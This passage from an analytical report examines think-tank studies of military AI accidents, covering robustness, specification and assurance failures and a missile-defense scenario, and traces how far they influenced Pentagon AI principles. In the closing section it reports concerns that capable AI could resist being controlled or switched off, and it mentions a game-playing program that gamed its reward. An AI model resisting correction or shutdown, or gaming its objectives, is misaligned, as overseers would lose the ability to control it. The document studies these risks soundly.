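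### Robustness, specification and assurance

The brief sorts failures into three types, a scheme that came from DeepMind's safety researchers. In a failure of robustness, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In a failure of assurance, people can't properly monitor or control the system while it runs. CSET covers the technical side in a companion series called *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. (Lewis commented on drafts of at least three of its papers, and Scharre on one.)

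Engineers can show that many kinds of aircraft are extremely unlikely to fail, but CSET points out that nobody can yet do the same for machine learning. CSET's paper on robustness gives the example of a program that can tell cats from dogs but can't recognize a fish, because it was never trained on images of fish.

In one of the brief's civilian scenarios, a phone app that detects skin cancer often misses cancers on dark skin because its developers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. Hundreds of Black Americans die as a result. In one of the two military scenarios, a missile-defense system called Global Eye mistakes a glare for missiles. In the other, insurgents steal the code of a targeting program and paint school buses so that the program will mark them as enemy vehicles. American analysts, who still have to order any strikes, order them on the buses, killing 140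 children.

Global Eye fires only if its software detects a launch "with high certainty". That sounds like a safeguard, but Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain why such a score can mislead. The program must divide 100 percent among the answers it knows. It usually does this by computing a number *z* for each answer and converting the numbers into scores. With two possible answers, the score for a launch is

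$$p_{\text{launch}}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{launch}}}}{e^{z_{\text{launch}}}+e^{z_{\text{no launch}}}}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two numbers. In an invented example, a real launch produces 12 for "launch" and 5 for "no launch", which gives a score of 99.9 percent. A strange glare might fit both answers badly and produce 3 and −4, but the difference is still 7, so the score is still 99.9 percent. The program can't answer "neither", and adding that option wouldn't solve the problem, because developers can't collect examples of everything a sensor might see.

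Engineers call a program well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. A program that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not stay so in the field, where the mix of cases is different. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a real attack each year, and the program catches every attack but also raises a false alarm once every ten years on average. About ten of every 11 alarms will then be false, whatever confidence the program displays.

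One partial remedy is to train several programs and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This often works, but the programs may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make a false alarm more convincing.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) discuss specification by distinguishing what designers want, the simpler goal they give the system, and what the system does. Amazon wanted software that would pick out strong job applicants, but its engineers trained it to prefer résumés like those of people the company had already hired, and the software gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's". Testers usually catch cruder failures, such as the program that earned points in a boat-racing game by circling a harbor and repeatedly setting itself on fire. Rudner and Toner worry more about errors that appear only after long use or on a large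 scale.

In one of the brief's civilian scenarios, managers tell factory software to prevent unplanned stoppages on the packaging line, and the software destroys the machines that make the chips, leaving nothing to package. One weakness of this scenario is that the destruction depends on an unknown mechanical flaw, which the software could have exploited on purpose only if the flaw had somehow appeared in its simulations. The wildfire scenario is easier to believe, partly because California drivers reported something similar in 2017. In it, navigation apps send people onto side roads with little traffic, but the roads are empty because the fire is coming.

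Arnold and Toner give no military example of a specification failure, but the Amazon case suggests one. An armed force might train targeting software on its analysts' past judgments about who was a fighter. The designers would want it to find fighters, but they would have trained it to find people whom analysts would call fighters. Some of those judgments would be wrong, as they were in many of the Afghan cases that Lewis studied, and the software would learn those mistakes too. It could still pass its tests if the testers used the same records as the answer key.

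Assurance is difficult partly because nobody can test every input. Even a picture of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Companies therefore check a sample of a system's decisions. If they check 3,000 and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. That may be good enough for a shopping website, but a company learns very little from it about rare and extreme cases.

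The alternative is to understand why a system behaves as it does. The series' paper on interpretability, also by Rudner and Toner (2021), begins with a formula that predicts a person's salary from age and schooling. Each factor has its own number, so anybody can see which counts for more. A deep neural network has millions or billions of such numbers, and researchers can read all of them and still not know why the program mistook a cat for a dog. They can map the parts of a picture that most affected the answer, and one map showed that a program recognized a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. But the maps don't show what would have led to a different answer. A neural network also can't explain a decision to a court-martial, as a soldier can. Rudner and Toner suggest using simpler models where possible.

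People may also fail to act on what they see. In the brief's ambulance scenario, software steers New York's emergency patients to hospitals with free beds, and it works very well for two months. On January 1 it starts sending nearly everyone to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out to be right. The notes cite Scharre's 2016 study as one inspiration, and the scenario resembles his story of the F-22 computers that shut down at the international date line.

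The brief's closest military example of an assurance failure is a passing mention of Navy ship collisions that investigators blamed on poor controls. One was the 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the USS *John S. McCain*, whose touch-screen steering system did not use machine learning. The Patriot crews that trusted their computers in 2003 are a better example. Toner told Tadjdeh in an interview for *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong* that the military could face all three types of failure, but called robustness a top concern.

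### The missile-defense scenario

Global Eye belongs to U.S. Strategic Command and can launch interceptors by itself. The table lists the steps of the accident in order. The safeguards in the last column are not from the brief.

| What happens | What has to go wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A glare over the Bering Strait looks like missile launches | The software misreads a glare its designers did not foresee | A different kind of sensor that has to agree |
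| Global Eye fires its interceptors | The designers have left out human approval | An officer with the time and authority to refuse |
| Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders think they are under attack | Nobody warns Beijing, or Beijing doesn't believe the warning | A hotline call, and radar crews who work out where the interceptors are going |
| The commanders order a retaliatory strike | They think they can't afford to wait | Forces that could survive an attack and retaliate later |

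Besides the Soviet false alarm of 1983, *The Moonrise Problem* describes one on 5 October 1960, when an American radar station in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The radar's signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Officers doubted the report because the system was new, tensions were fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Sunlight on clouds, which caused the 1983 alarm, probably wouldn't set off a radar, and the moon's echo wouldn't set off a satellite that detects the heat of rocket engines. Requiring both a radar and a satellite to detect an attack would probably have prevented both alarms, though it would also make the defense more likely to miss a real missile.

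The second step is a design choice. Arnold and Toner justify it on the grounds that a few seconds' delay can make an interceptor miss. This is convincing for rockets fired from nearby, but an intercontinental missile takes around half an hour to arrive, so a system like Global Eye could often give an officer a minute to look. Without human supervision, such a system would also probably have needed senior officials' approval under the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

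An officer won't always prevent an accident either. The brief's notes list two inspirations for the scenario: Petrov, who stopped a false alarm, and the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The Chinese response is the least convincing part of the scenario. Arnold and Toner don't explain why China reacts to interceptors over the Bering Strait before Russia, which borders the strait, or why Chinese commanders would take them for an attack. They also don't say whether the retaliation is nuclear. In a real accident in March 2022, an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan. CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) describes fears that Pakistan would respond in kind, but it didn't. A missile that lands in your country is a more obvious provocation than interceptors that hit nothing, but this one caused no casualties, and the two countries were not in a crisis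 at the time.

More invented numbers illustrate how much a crisis could matter. Suppose the glare has fooled the software, but three safeguards remain: an American officer must approve the launch, Chinese radar crews may recognize the interceptors, and Chinese commanders may decide to wait. In calm times, each safeguard fails one time in ten, so all three fail once in 1,000. In a crisis, each fails half the time, so all three fail once in eight. If crises take up 2 percent of the time, they account for about 72 percent of the danger. Removing the American officer makes a disaster ten times as likely in calm times but only twice as likely in a crisis, when the officer would be more inclined to believe the alarm.

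Better software could prevent the robustness failure that starts the scenario. The human misjudgment at the end depends more on whether Chinese leaders think their forces could survive an attack, which was Geist and Lohn's subject.

### What makes accidents more likely or more harmful

Arnold and Toner list five conditions. Three mainly make accidents more likely:

- Competitive pressure, which leads companies and armed forces to cut corners. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. The plane didn't use machine learning.
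- Complexity, which makes an error harder to notice and lets it spread through connected parts. Here they rely on Perrow.
- Untrained or distracted users. A program that answers plain questions looks as if it needs no training, and even trained people lose attention after hours of watching a system that works.

The other two mainly make accidents worse. A very fast system can do serious damage before anyone notices a problem. A model with many copies can make the same error in many places at once. Scharre had the same worry about identical weapons.

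The list is sensible but hard to use, because it doesn't rank the conditions or explain how they combine. Some conditions make the remedies for others less effective. For example, training is little help to an operator if the system finishes acting before they can read the screen.

### Four recommendations, mostly for civilian agencies

The first recommendation is that the federal government consider building a repository of reports on AI accidents and near misses. The brief doesn't name an agency to run it. The repository would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation accidents and the centers through which companies and government share information about cyberattacks. Officials could encourage companies to report by keeping commercial secrets confidential, or require some reports by law. Companies probably need such incentives or requirements. *A Collaborative,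 Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that without laws or reporting standards, a developer has little reason to admit to a problem that could damage its reputation or get it sued.

Arnold and Toner also recommended that the federal government fund safety research. They wrote that the government and private industry were spending billions of dollars a year on AI research and development but almost nothing on safety. The defense authorization act for 2021 had called on the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to invest in "trustworthy AI", but it was unclear how much money would follow. In a later CSET paper, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) mapped existing work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which tries to teach a system what people want.

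Congress would fund a National AI Testbed, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would build it. Developers could use its shared data and test environments to look for failures in their systems. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would help develop standards for their own fields. A testbed could have revealed the skin-cancer app's failure if the test data had included enough patients with dark skin. It would be less likely to reveal Global Eye's error, because somebody would first have to think of testing for glare. Developers might also tune their systems to pass the tests without making them safer, which would be a specification failure in the testing program itself.

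The last recommendation is to work with other countries, both through joint research with allies and through the International Organization for Standardization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Arnold and Toner also think cooperation with China may be possible, and cite Imbrie and Kania's work for CSET on that question.

None of the brief's proposals assigns work to the Defense Department. The testbed was supposed to be open to public as well as private systems, but the military would be very unlikely to put a secret missile-defense program on a shared platform. The proposals therefore largely leave out the brief's most frightening scenario. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) addresses this gap more directly, arguing that military systems built on large general-purpose models should have to meet the same kind of established assurance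 frameworks as other safety-critical systems.

### Counting accidents

Arnold and Toner acknowledge that they invented their scenarios, most of which they based on real events. Such scenarios can show that a failure is possible and help people spot missing safeguards, but they can't show how often such failures will happen. Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

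The brief had little data to draw on. It lists crashes involving self-driving cars, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and a hospital algorithm biased against Black patients. Many of its cases come from the AI Incident Database, then a young project that gathered public reports. The notes cite nine of the database's entries, all numbered 74 or lower, including one on the 737 MAX.

Even a much larger collection would not have given an accident rate, because nobody was counting how often people used AI without one. Reporting habits also distort the totals. If one navy has 100 near misses in a year and reports 60, while another has 200 and reports 20, the second will look safer. A government that judged its captains by these reports would encourage them to report less.

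CSET's later work made incidents easier to compare. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out the elements analysts should look for when deciding whether AI had caused harm, and let each group adapt the definitions. CSET's summary of the framework separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. The distinction matters for military cases because the most instructive event may be a false alarm that hurt nobody. CSET began applying its classification to incidents in the database in June 2022 and stopped in June 2024, after classifying nearly 300.

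MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses some of that work, taking ten of its 13 categories of harm from CSET. A language model rates how severe each incident was, so the tracker can cover far more incidents than a few human readers could, but it can only rate incidents that somebody has reported. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, January 2025) describes what a mandatory reporting system should collect and proposes combining that system with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

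It is unclear whether any reporting system in 2026 is designed to cover military AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Public databases can include military accidents that reach the news, as the Patriot shootdowns did, but they will miss most of what happens inside secret programs. Armed forces investigate their own accidents and usually sort them by injuries and the cost of the damage. If software marked a school bus as an enemy vehicle and an analyst rejected the target, there would be no injury or damage, and the people responsible for other copies of the software might never learn of the error.

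## How far the analyses reached defense officials

Arnold and Toner gave the Pentagon nothing to do, but most of the other authors wanted defense officials to read their work and act on it. It is hard to tell how often that happened, because officials rarely explain where they got an idea. Evidence that a study reached them can take several forms, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Officials attended a workshop or briefing.
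2. A government office paid for the study.
3. The author advised officials or took a government job.
4. Officials cited the study in a public document.
5. Officials adopted a policy that the study proposed.
6. The armed forces changed what they do because of it.

The order is debatable, because an office that pays for a study wants an answer before it knows what the answer will be, whereas an official can cite a study after reading one page. For the last two, a policy's resemblance to a proposal also isn't enough, because officials might have done the same thing anyway.

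### Workshops and contracts

RAND used the last of Geist and Lohn's three workshops both to inform officials and to ask them how they would handle the problems raised in the earlier sessions. The group reached no consensus on the tricks that the AI expert had described in San Francisco, possibly because most of those present didn't know the technical details. Participants also thought that institutional pressures at home and abroad discouraged the United States from moving far from its existing mix of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Even an official who was convinced that AI threatened those forces might therefore have been unable to change the plans.

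The Navy's funding is somewhat better evidence. The Navy paid for Lewis's safety plan and for the list of questions by Stumborg and colleagues, so somebody there presumably wanted both. But it paid through a standing contract that covers much of CNA's work, which is weaker evidence of interest in any one study than a special commission would be.

For the 2021 study, the Pentagon mostly influenced CNA rather than the reverse. The department had already adopted its ethical principles, and CNA was trying to make them usable. Besides an official list of questions, Stumborg's team wanted the armed forces to include risk checklists in their doctrine and planning, and to fund research on technology that would make ethical use easier. The sponsors agreed to publish the study, partly to show that the department was open about its use of AI. This suggests they weren't embarrassed by the study, but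 it isn't evidence that they followed its advice.

### Former officials at the institutes

Several people at these institutes had previously been government officials. Scharre had worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, Danzig had been Secretary of the Navy, and Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research organization. Robert Work, who had worried about "Terminators" as deputy secretary of defense in 2016, was a senior fellow at CNAS by 2019.

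These careers make it difficult to say who influenced whom. Former officials know which questions matter to the Pentagon and whom to call with an answer, so defense officials are more likely to consider their studies. Those studies are also more likely to agree with what defense officials already think. For example, when the department's advisers endorsed "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2019, they were repeating a phrase from the 2012 directive, which was issued before Scharre worked at CNAS. The phrase is therefore not evidence of the think tank's influence.

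An author who later takes office can more easily act on a study, but a job title alone doesn't show that they did. Showing that would require a decision they made or a text they drafted.

### Whom the Defense Innovation Board consulted

The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advised the Defense Department's leaders, left an unusually good record of what it read and whom it consulted. It published its recommendations on the ethics of military AI, *AI Principles*, on 31 October 2019. The recommendations are fairly short, but a 74-page supporting document has footnotes and a list of the people consulted. The Board did not speak for the department, which alone could decide whether to accept its advice.

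The institutes probably weren't the reason the project began, since the Pentagon had other reasons that didn't depend on RAND or CNAS writing about accidents. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), the Secretary of Defense made the original request in 2018. In its AI strategy that year, the department promised guiding principles, and Congress told the head of the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to help develop ethical and legal policies. The Defense Innovation Board also hoped that openness about the military's values would help repair its ties with universities and technology companies, which had weakened over the previous 30 years.

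The Board named about 70 outside experts it had consulted. Five of them had posts at the four institutes: Danzig, who sat on the boards of CNAS and RAND; Work from CNAS; Lewis from CNA; and Matheny and Michael Page from CSET. The Board also interviewed Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania. CNA also had access through a working group that met monthly inside the department to help the Board.

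The institutes were among many groups the Board heard from. It also talked to people from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and it received almost 200 pages of public comments. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials "cross-examined" a draft of the principles, and they probably had more power to change it than any think tank did.

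Scharre, Geist and Lohn are not on the list, but the Board may still have spoken to them, since several experts asked it to withhold their names.

### A footnote on escalation

The Board did cite some of the studies. It warned that time pressure could lead armed forces to field systems they poorly understood, which might cause accidents, unintended engagements or a "flash war". In a footnote to this warning, it listed four sources: Geist and Lohn's paper, a 2019 volume from SIPRI's project on nuclear risk, CNAS's project on AI and international stability, and Danzig's *Technology Roulette*.

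The Board's citation of the RAND paper is the clearest evidence that the studies reached people writing advice for the Pentagon, though it is easy to overstate. The Board dated the paper "108" and gave its subject as the risk of "International War" instead of nuclear war. The link leads to the right paper, so these are only slips, but they suggest that somebody added the reference in a hurry. The Board didn't discuss Geist and Lohn's argument about tracking missile launchers in the document.

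The evidence of influence on the passage is strongest for Danzig. The Board consulted him, cited him, and wrote of "emergent effects of tightly coupled systems", which combines "emergent", one of his favorite terms, with Perrow's "tightly coupled". Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* also uses Danzig's image of roulette to explain the Board's fear that a weapon might not perform as intended. But "emergent" is a common word in engineering, and the Board used it elsewhere to discuss a government research plan from 2016, two years before Danzig's report.

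Scharre wrote about a "flash war" in a 2016 study that the Board didn't cite. His ideas may have reached the Board indirectly through the CNAS project, which the Board referred readers to while it was still under way. He and Horowitz published the project's main report in 2021.

### Similar ideas with other sources

The Board's supporting document has much in common with the institutes' studies, but many of the similarities have an explanation other than the studies' influence.

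The Board divided responsibility for a weapon's behavior among the people who design, buy and test it, those who use it in combat, and those who deal with violations afterwards. This closely resembles the view of Lewis, whom the Board had interviewed and who wanted human control to cover the whole process of using force. But for the idea of nested layers of responsibility, the Board cited two papers from 2016, which predate Lewis's papers on the subject. Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, had written one and co-written the other. She was also the outside expert who helped write the Board's document, so the simplest explanation is that she used her own work.

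The Board also cited DeepMind's division of safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET built its 2021 brief around the same scheme, which it also took from DeepMind. If the Board had published after CSET, readers could have mistaken the shared scheme for CSET's influence on the Board.

Scharre had warned that war has no equivalent of the stock market's "circuit breakers". The Board also mentioned circuit breakers, and suggested that the Pentagon could build limits into its own systems, for example by restricting how much force they may use, requiring several levels of authorization, or keeping AI systems for cyber operations separate from one another. This is a useful response to Scharre's warning, but circuit breakers are so well known that the Board may have mentioned them without having him in mind.

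A similarity is stronger evidence of influence if it would be unlikely without any influence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an official has read a certain study. If 80 percent of officials who have read it and 60 percent of those who haven't would use a common phrase, finding that phrase raises the probability that the official read the study only to 57 percent. If 20 percent of readers and 1 percent of non-readers would use a rare phrase, finding it raises the probability to 95 percent. Most of the phrases that the Board shares with the institutes seem to be common ones.

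The Board also disagreed with Scharre on some points. It wrote that people can't be "in the loop" all the time, because AI systems act too often and too fast, and are too expensive to supervise, though people would remain responsible for what the systems did. It was more confident than Scharre about safety culture. The Navy's nuclear-powered ships had traveled more than 162 million miles without a reactor accident, and the Board saw that record as a standard for AI to build on. Scharre had doubted that autonomous weapons could match the submarine force's similar record.

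The table shows how each study fares on this evidence.

| Study | Evidence of contact with officials | Why it proves less than it might |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2016 | The Board used similar language | It didn't cite the study, and Scharre's own ties to Pentagon policy came earlier |
| Lewis on human control, 2018 | The Board interviewed him | For the most similar idea, it cited older work |
| Geist and Lohn, 2018 | Officials attended a workshop, and the Board cited the paper | One footnote, with no discussion of the main argument |
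| Danzig, 2018 | The Board consulted and cited him | Other sources used some of the same terms |
| Lewis's safety plan, 2019 | The Navy paid for it | Payment doesn't show that the Navy carried it out |
| CNAS on international stability, 2021 | The Board cited the project in 2019 | The main report didn't exist yet |
| Stumborg and colleagues, 2021 | The Navy paid for it and agreed to release it | CNA was working from principles the Pentagon already had |
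| RAND's wargame, 2020; CSET's brief, 2021; CNAS on arms control, 2022 | None in the Board's documents | All three came out too late for the Board to cite |

The wargame is a useful check on the other cases. In 2019, the Board warned that AI could make it harder for countries to signal their intentions and easier to misread them. RAND published the same concern in 2020 as one of the main lessons of its game. The concern was evidently circulating among people who worked on the subject, so neither group needed to get it from the other.

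### More research on escalation

The Board made 12 recommendations to go with its principles. In one, it called on the Pentagon's policy office and Office of Net Assessment to invest in research on how AI affects competition, escalation, deterrence and strategic stability, and on commitments that could benefit several countries. These topics cover most of what Geist and Lohn wrote about and much of what CNAS was studying.

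The researchers had a modest influence, in that the advisers agreed with them that the problem needed more study. The Board also suggested using the Pentagon's federally funded research centers for related work on AI safety, which could mean more projects for organizations such as CNA and RAND. These steps would not necessarily change any weapons or war plans.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created, took up similar concerns. Klare's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021) describes how the commission spent two years working on strategies for bringing AI into military operations quickly. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) nevertheless had a chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare, and another on how to establish "justified confidence" in AI systems. The commission kept the chapter on warfare in its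 final report, under the title *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

Even a panel with a mandate for speed gave a whole chapter to what could go wrong. By 2021 the danger of escalation was an ordinary topic in official discussions of military AI, no longer just a worry for specialists. The institutes had helped keep the topic under discussion, but so had the campaigners, diplomats and engineers who were also talking to the government, and a chapter heading is not evidence of whose arguments persuaded the commissioners.

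### The word "escalatory"

The Board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In 2020 Mark Esper, the Secretary of Defense, adopted five principles with the same names, a clear case of a policy following a recommendation. Comparing the two wordings shows how much of the concern about escalation survived.

"Governable" was the principle closest to the institutes' fears. The Board wanted people, or the system itself, to be able to shut down any deployed system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Department of Defense kept the ability to shut systems down but shortened the phrase to "unintended behavior". This removed "escalatory", the only word in the five principles that referred directly to the danger of widening a war.

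Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences between the two versions to lawyers, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. That is believable, because unintended escalation is a kind of unintended behavior, and a lawyer could reasonably think that mentioning it separately added nothing. But mentioning it would have reminded engineers to test for something they might otherwise overlook. A team testing a patrol drone will check whether it hits the wrong boat, but may not think to check whether a foreign captain would mistake one of its normal turns for an attack.

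Restoring the word would have fixed only part of the problem, because both versions deal only with unintended behavior. The missile-tracking system that Geist and Lohn describe would frighten a rival by working as designed, and an off switch would help only if the owner were willing to give up the system. The principle addresses the danger of malfunction, which the 2012 directive already covered, but does little to reduce the danger of provocation.

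The Board also chose not to require that people be able to switch off every AI system completely. It pointed out that the military already uses weapons that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could put the department at a disadvantage. This is partly fair, since nobody can recall an ordinary missile, but Scharre's example of the Harpy shows that it matters whether the weapon flies for minutes or for hours.

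The principle on reliability was also changed, perhaps by the lawyers. The Board had asked for testing of each system's "safety, security, and robustness", and the Pentagon replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". A targeting program that is right 99 percent of the time in normal conditions is effective, but it isn't robust if it fails whenever there is smoke. Brittleness was one of the institutes' most consistent warnings, so this change also moved the final text away from their advice. A conscientious tester could still check for brittleness as part of testing for safety.

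### Human control of nuclear launch

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre discussed, among other measures, a promise that a person would make every decision to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France publicly committed to this in 2022. China followed in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This appears to be the institutes' greatest success, since Washington and Beijing agree on few ideas from think tanks.

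But American officials already opposed automatic launch before CNAS published that list. In August 2019 two scholars with ties to the Air Force, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in an article that the United States needed its own "dead hand", an AI-based command system comparable to the Soviet Perimeter. The Defense Innovation Board noted in its supporting document that academics and senior defense leaders had reacted to the proposal with serious skepticism. Later in August, at an event at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Shanahan and Work both said they personally thought nobody should deploy such a system.

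Shanahan was the Pentagon's chief advocate of AI and had said that he didn't want to face an enemy whose forces were fully equipped with it when America's were not. Even he opposed using it for nuclear launch, which suggests that CNAS had little persuading left to do in Washington. Robert Work is harder to classify as either an analyst or an official, because he spoke as a fellow at CNAS but people listened to him largely because he had been deputy secretary of defense.

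The Board itself made no recommendation on the subject. None of its five principles or 12 recommendations mentions nuclear weapons, and it discussed the dead-hand proposal in a footnote, in a passage about giving leaders time to step back from a crisis. When it praised the safety of the Navy's reactors, it added that it wasn't arguing for AI in the nuclear forces.

If Horowitz and Scharre were right that most countries would promise only what they already intended to do, the idea spread because it required so little of them. Horowitz and Scharre may have given governments a way to tell each other what officials already believed, rather than changed anyone's mind. The proposals that would have required governments to give something up, such as limits on AI for finding missile launchers, have no comparable record of support.

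The promise to keep a human in charge also doesn't cover the case that worried Geist and Lohn more, in which a person makes the decision based on bad advice from a program. Any government that has made the promise could buy such a program without violating it.

### From principles to practice

Soon after the Board published its recommendations, CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) called them a milestone but argued that adopting and implementing them would be the real challenge. It said the principles would need strong leadership from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, support from senior officers and more technical experts inside the department.

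The Board had asked the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the government, to assess how well the Defense Department could test AI. MITRE concluded that the department's facilities and procedures were not yet ready for large-scale testing, and that the department lacked tools for checking whether machine learning models were fit for their purpose. The department was funding some work on making AI explainable, but MITRE found no office under the Secretary of Defense with a program for the earliest stages of research on testing AI.

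The Pentagon couldn't simply copy the technology companies' methods. A company can try a new model on some of its customers and compare the results, but a military that did this in combat would expose its own soldiers to an untested system. Companies also control most of their data, while the Pentagon has old computers, several classified networks, and battlefields it doesn't control. MITRE thought better simulations would have to make up for some of these differences, though a simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought of.

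The department therefore could not fully meet the principle of reliability when Esper adopted it. The principle could still be useful, since a goal can be a reason to build the tools needed to meet it. But adopting the wording took very little effort, so judging whether the studies made weapons safer requires looking at what happened afterwards.

Stumborg and colleagues offer one clue. In December 2021, almost two years after the Pentagon adopted its principles, they still called policies and principles on AI ethics "unactionable" and wanted the department to move from stating its principles to carrying them out. CNA had an interest in saying more work was needed, but the Navy was paying for this work, so somebody there probably agreed that it was needed.

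By then the institutes' concerns had become part of how the Pentagon talked about AI. Evidence of a change in practice could be a contract that required a drone to recognize surrender, or a commander's decision to keep a system in port because it had failed a test in bad weather. The armed forces have little reason to publish such cases, and if the commander's decision prevented an accident, there would be no accident to report.

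## What the analyses said about more general AI risk

The Pentagon's 2020 principles call for people to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Some AI researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system could stop people from switching it off. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The think-tank studies mostly dealt with much more limited systems.

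### What each study said

In 2016, Scharre discussed AGI only in a single footnote. In the main text, he wrote that autonomous systems are brittle because they can't step outside their instructions and use common sense. In the footnote, he allowed that a general system could in theory do this, but added that such systems "would introduce other potentially more serious challenges". He didn't describe those challenges, and referred readers to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

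The footnote makes a large concession, because it implies that a smarter machine might not be brittle, the problem much of the study is about, and might still be more dangerous. Scharre's definition of losing control would cover a general system, because he counts any behavior that departs from the operator's intentions. His idea of damage potential fits less well. He assumes that a failing weapon will run out of missiles or finish its task, and that its operators will eventually find out what it did. A system that could copy itself would have no such limit, and it might be able to hide what it had done.

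Danzig put "loss of control" in the subtitle of his 2018 report, and CNAS's summary predicts that the national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". The phrase refers to accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, none of which requires a machine smarter than the people using it. Danzig came closer to the concern about more general AI when he told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons can't copy themselves.

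Geist and Lohn discussed superintelligence at more length, summarizing Bostrom's view that an AI able to improve itself might become superhuman within hours or minutes while making few or no mistakes. In his view, it would then either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity, deliberately or as a side effect. They also recorded what each camp in their workshops tended to think.

| Camp | View of superintelligence |
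|---|---|
| Complacents | Unlikely to exist, but probably safer than humans if it did |
| Alarmists | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity, intentionally or not |
| Subversionists | Able to resist both an enemy's tricks and human control |

The Subversionists thought ordinary AI was easy to fool, but they expected a superintelligence to be too hard for an enemy to trick or for its owner to control. If they were right, a military that made its AI impossible to manipulate might also find it harder to correct.

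CNA's work on control dealt with more ordinary failures. The risks in Lewis's plan for the Navy, such as unpredictable behavior and tampering, could affect a general system as well as a narrow one. One question from Stumborg and colleagues is whether a system can detect its own unintended behavior and shut itself down, which assumes that the system would cooperate. In RAND's 2020 wargame, China's fictional AI confused people, but it was still fighting for China.

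Arnold and Toner didn't mention AGI or superintelligence in their 2021 brief for CSET, but they did write that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", either because its designers built it that way or because it learned to during training. Their scenario illustrates only the first possibility. A faulty instrument makes an airliner's autopilot bank hard on its way into Dallas. The pilots pull back on the controls, but the autopilot softens sudden inputs to keep the plane stable, and the plane crashes into a hotel. The resistance comes from a usually helpful feature that engineers gave the autopilot, not from any plan to stay in charge.

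By 2022, other people in defense and intelligence institutions were writing about the subject more directly. At the US government's National Intelligence University, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) took up "the question of control" in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. In *Singularity Race*, a master's thesis at the Army's staff college, Hopkins (2022) treated superintelligence as a military revolution. Neither work is evidence of official policy, but people at these institutions were evidently allowed to write about the topic.

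### RAND's reason for setting superintelligence aside

Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because they thought it would make the role of nuclear security "trivial". They argued that a benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war, while a malevolent one could use nuclear weapons but would have many other ways to kill everyone.

This works if superintelligence arrives complete, before anybody can react. If it takes months or years, or if governments merely think it is coming, nuclear policy would matter a great deal in the meantime, because leaders with nuclear weapons will have to decide what to do about a rival that seems close to building it. They might fear that the rival's AI will soon find their submarines or disable their command systems. They could sabotage its data centers, threaten war, or rush their own program and skip the safety tests.

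A simple calculation shows how belief alone could cause trouble. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, which would do the government *L* units of harm. An attack on the rival's program would prevent this with probability *s*, and would cost *C*, including any retaliation. The attack looks worthwhile when

$$p\,s\,L > C$$

With invented values of 100 for *L* and one half for *s*, a cyberattack with a cost of 5 looks worthwhile once *p* is above 10 percent, while a missile strike with a cost of 40 doesn't look worthwhile until *p* is above 80 percent. Nuclear deterrence still discourages the missile strike by raising its cost, but it does less to discourage low-cost sabotage, which could escalate. The formula uses the probability of superintelligence that leaders believe, not the true one, and a company could change that belief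 with a boastful press release.

Geist and Lohn argued that a missile-tracking system could be destabilizing if a rival merely believed it worked, and the people at their workshops agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible. Both points apply at least as well to a program that seems about to produce superintelligence.

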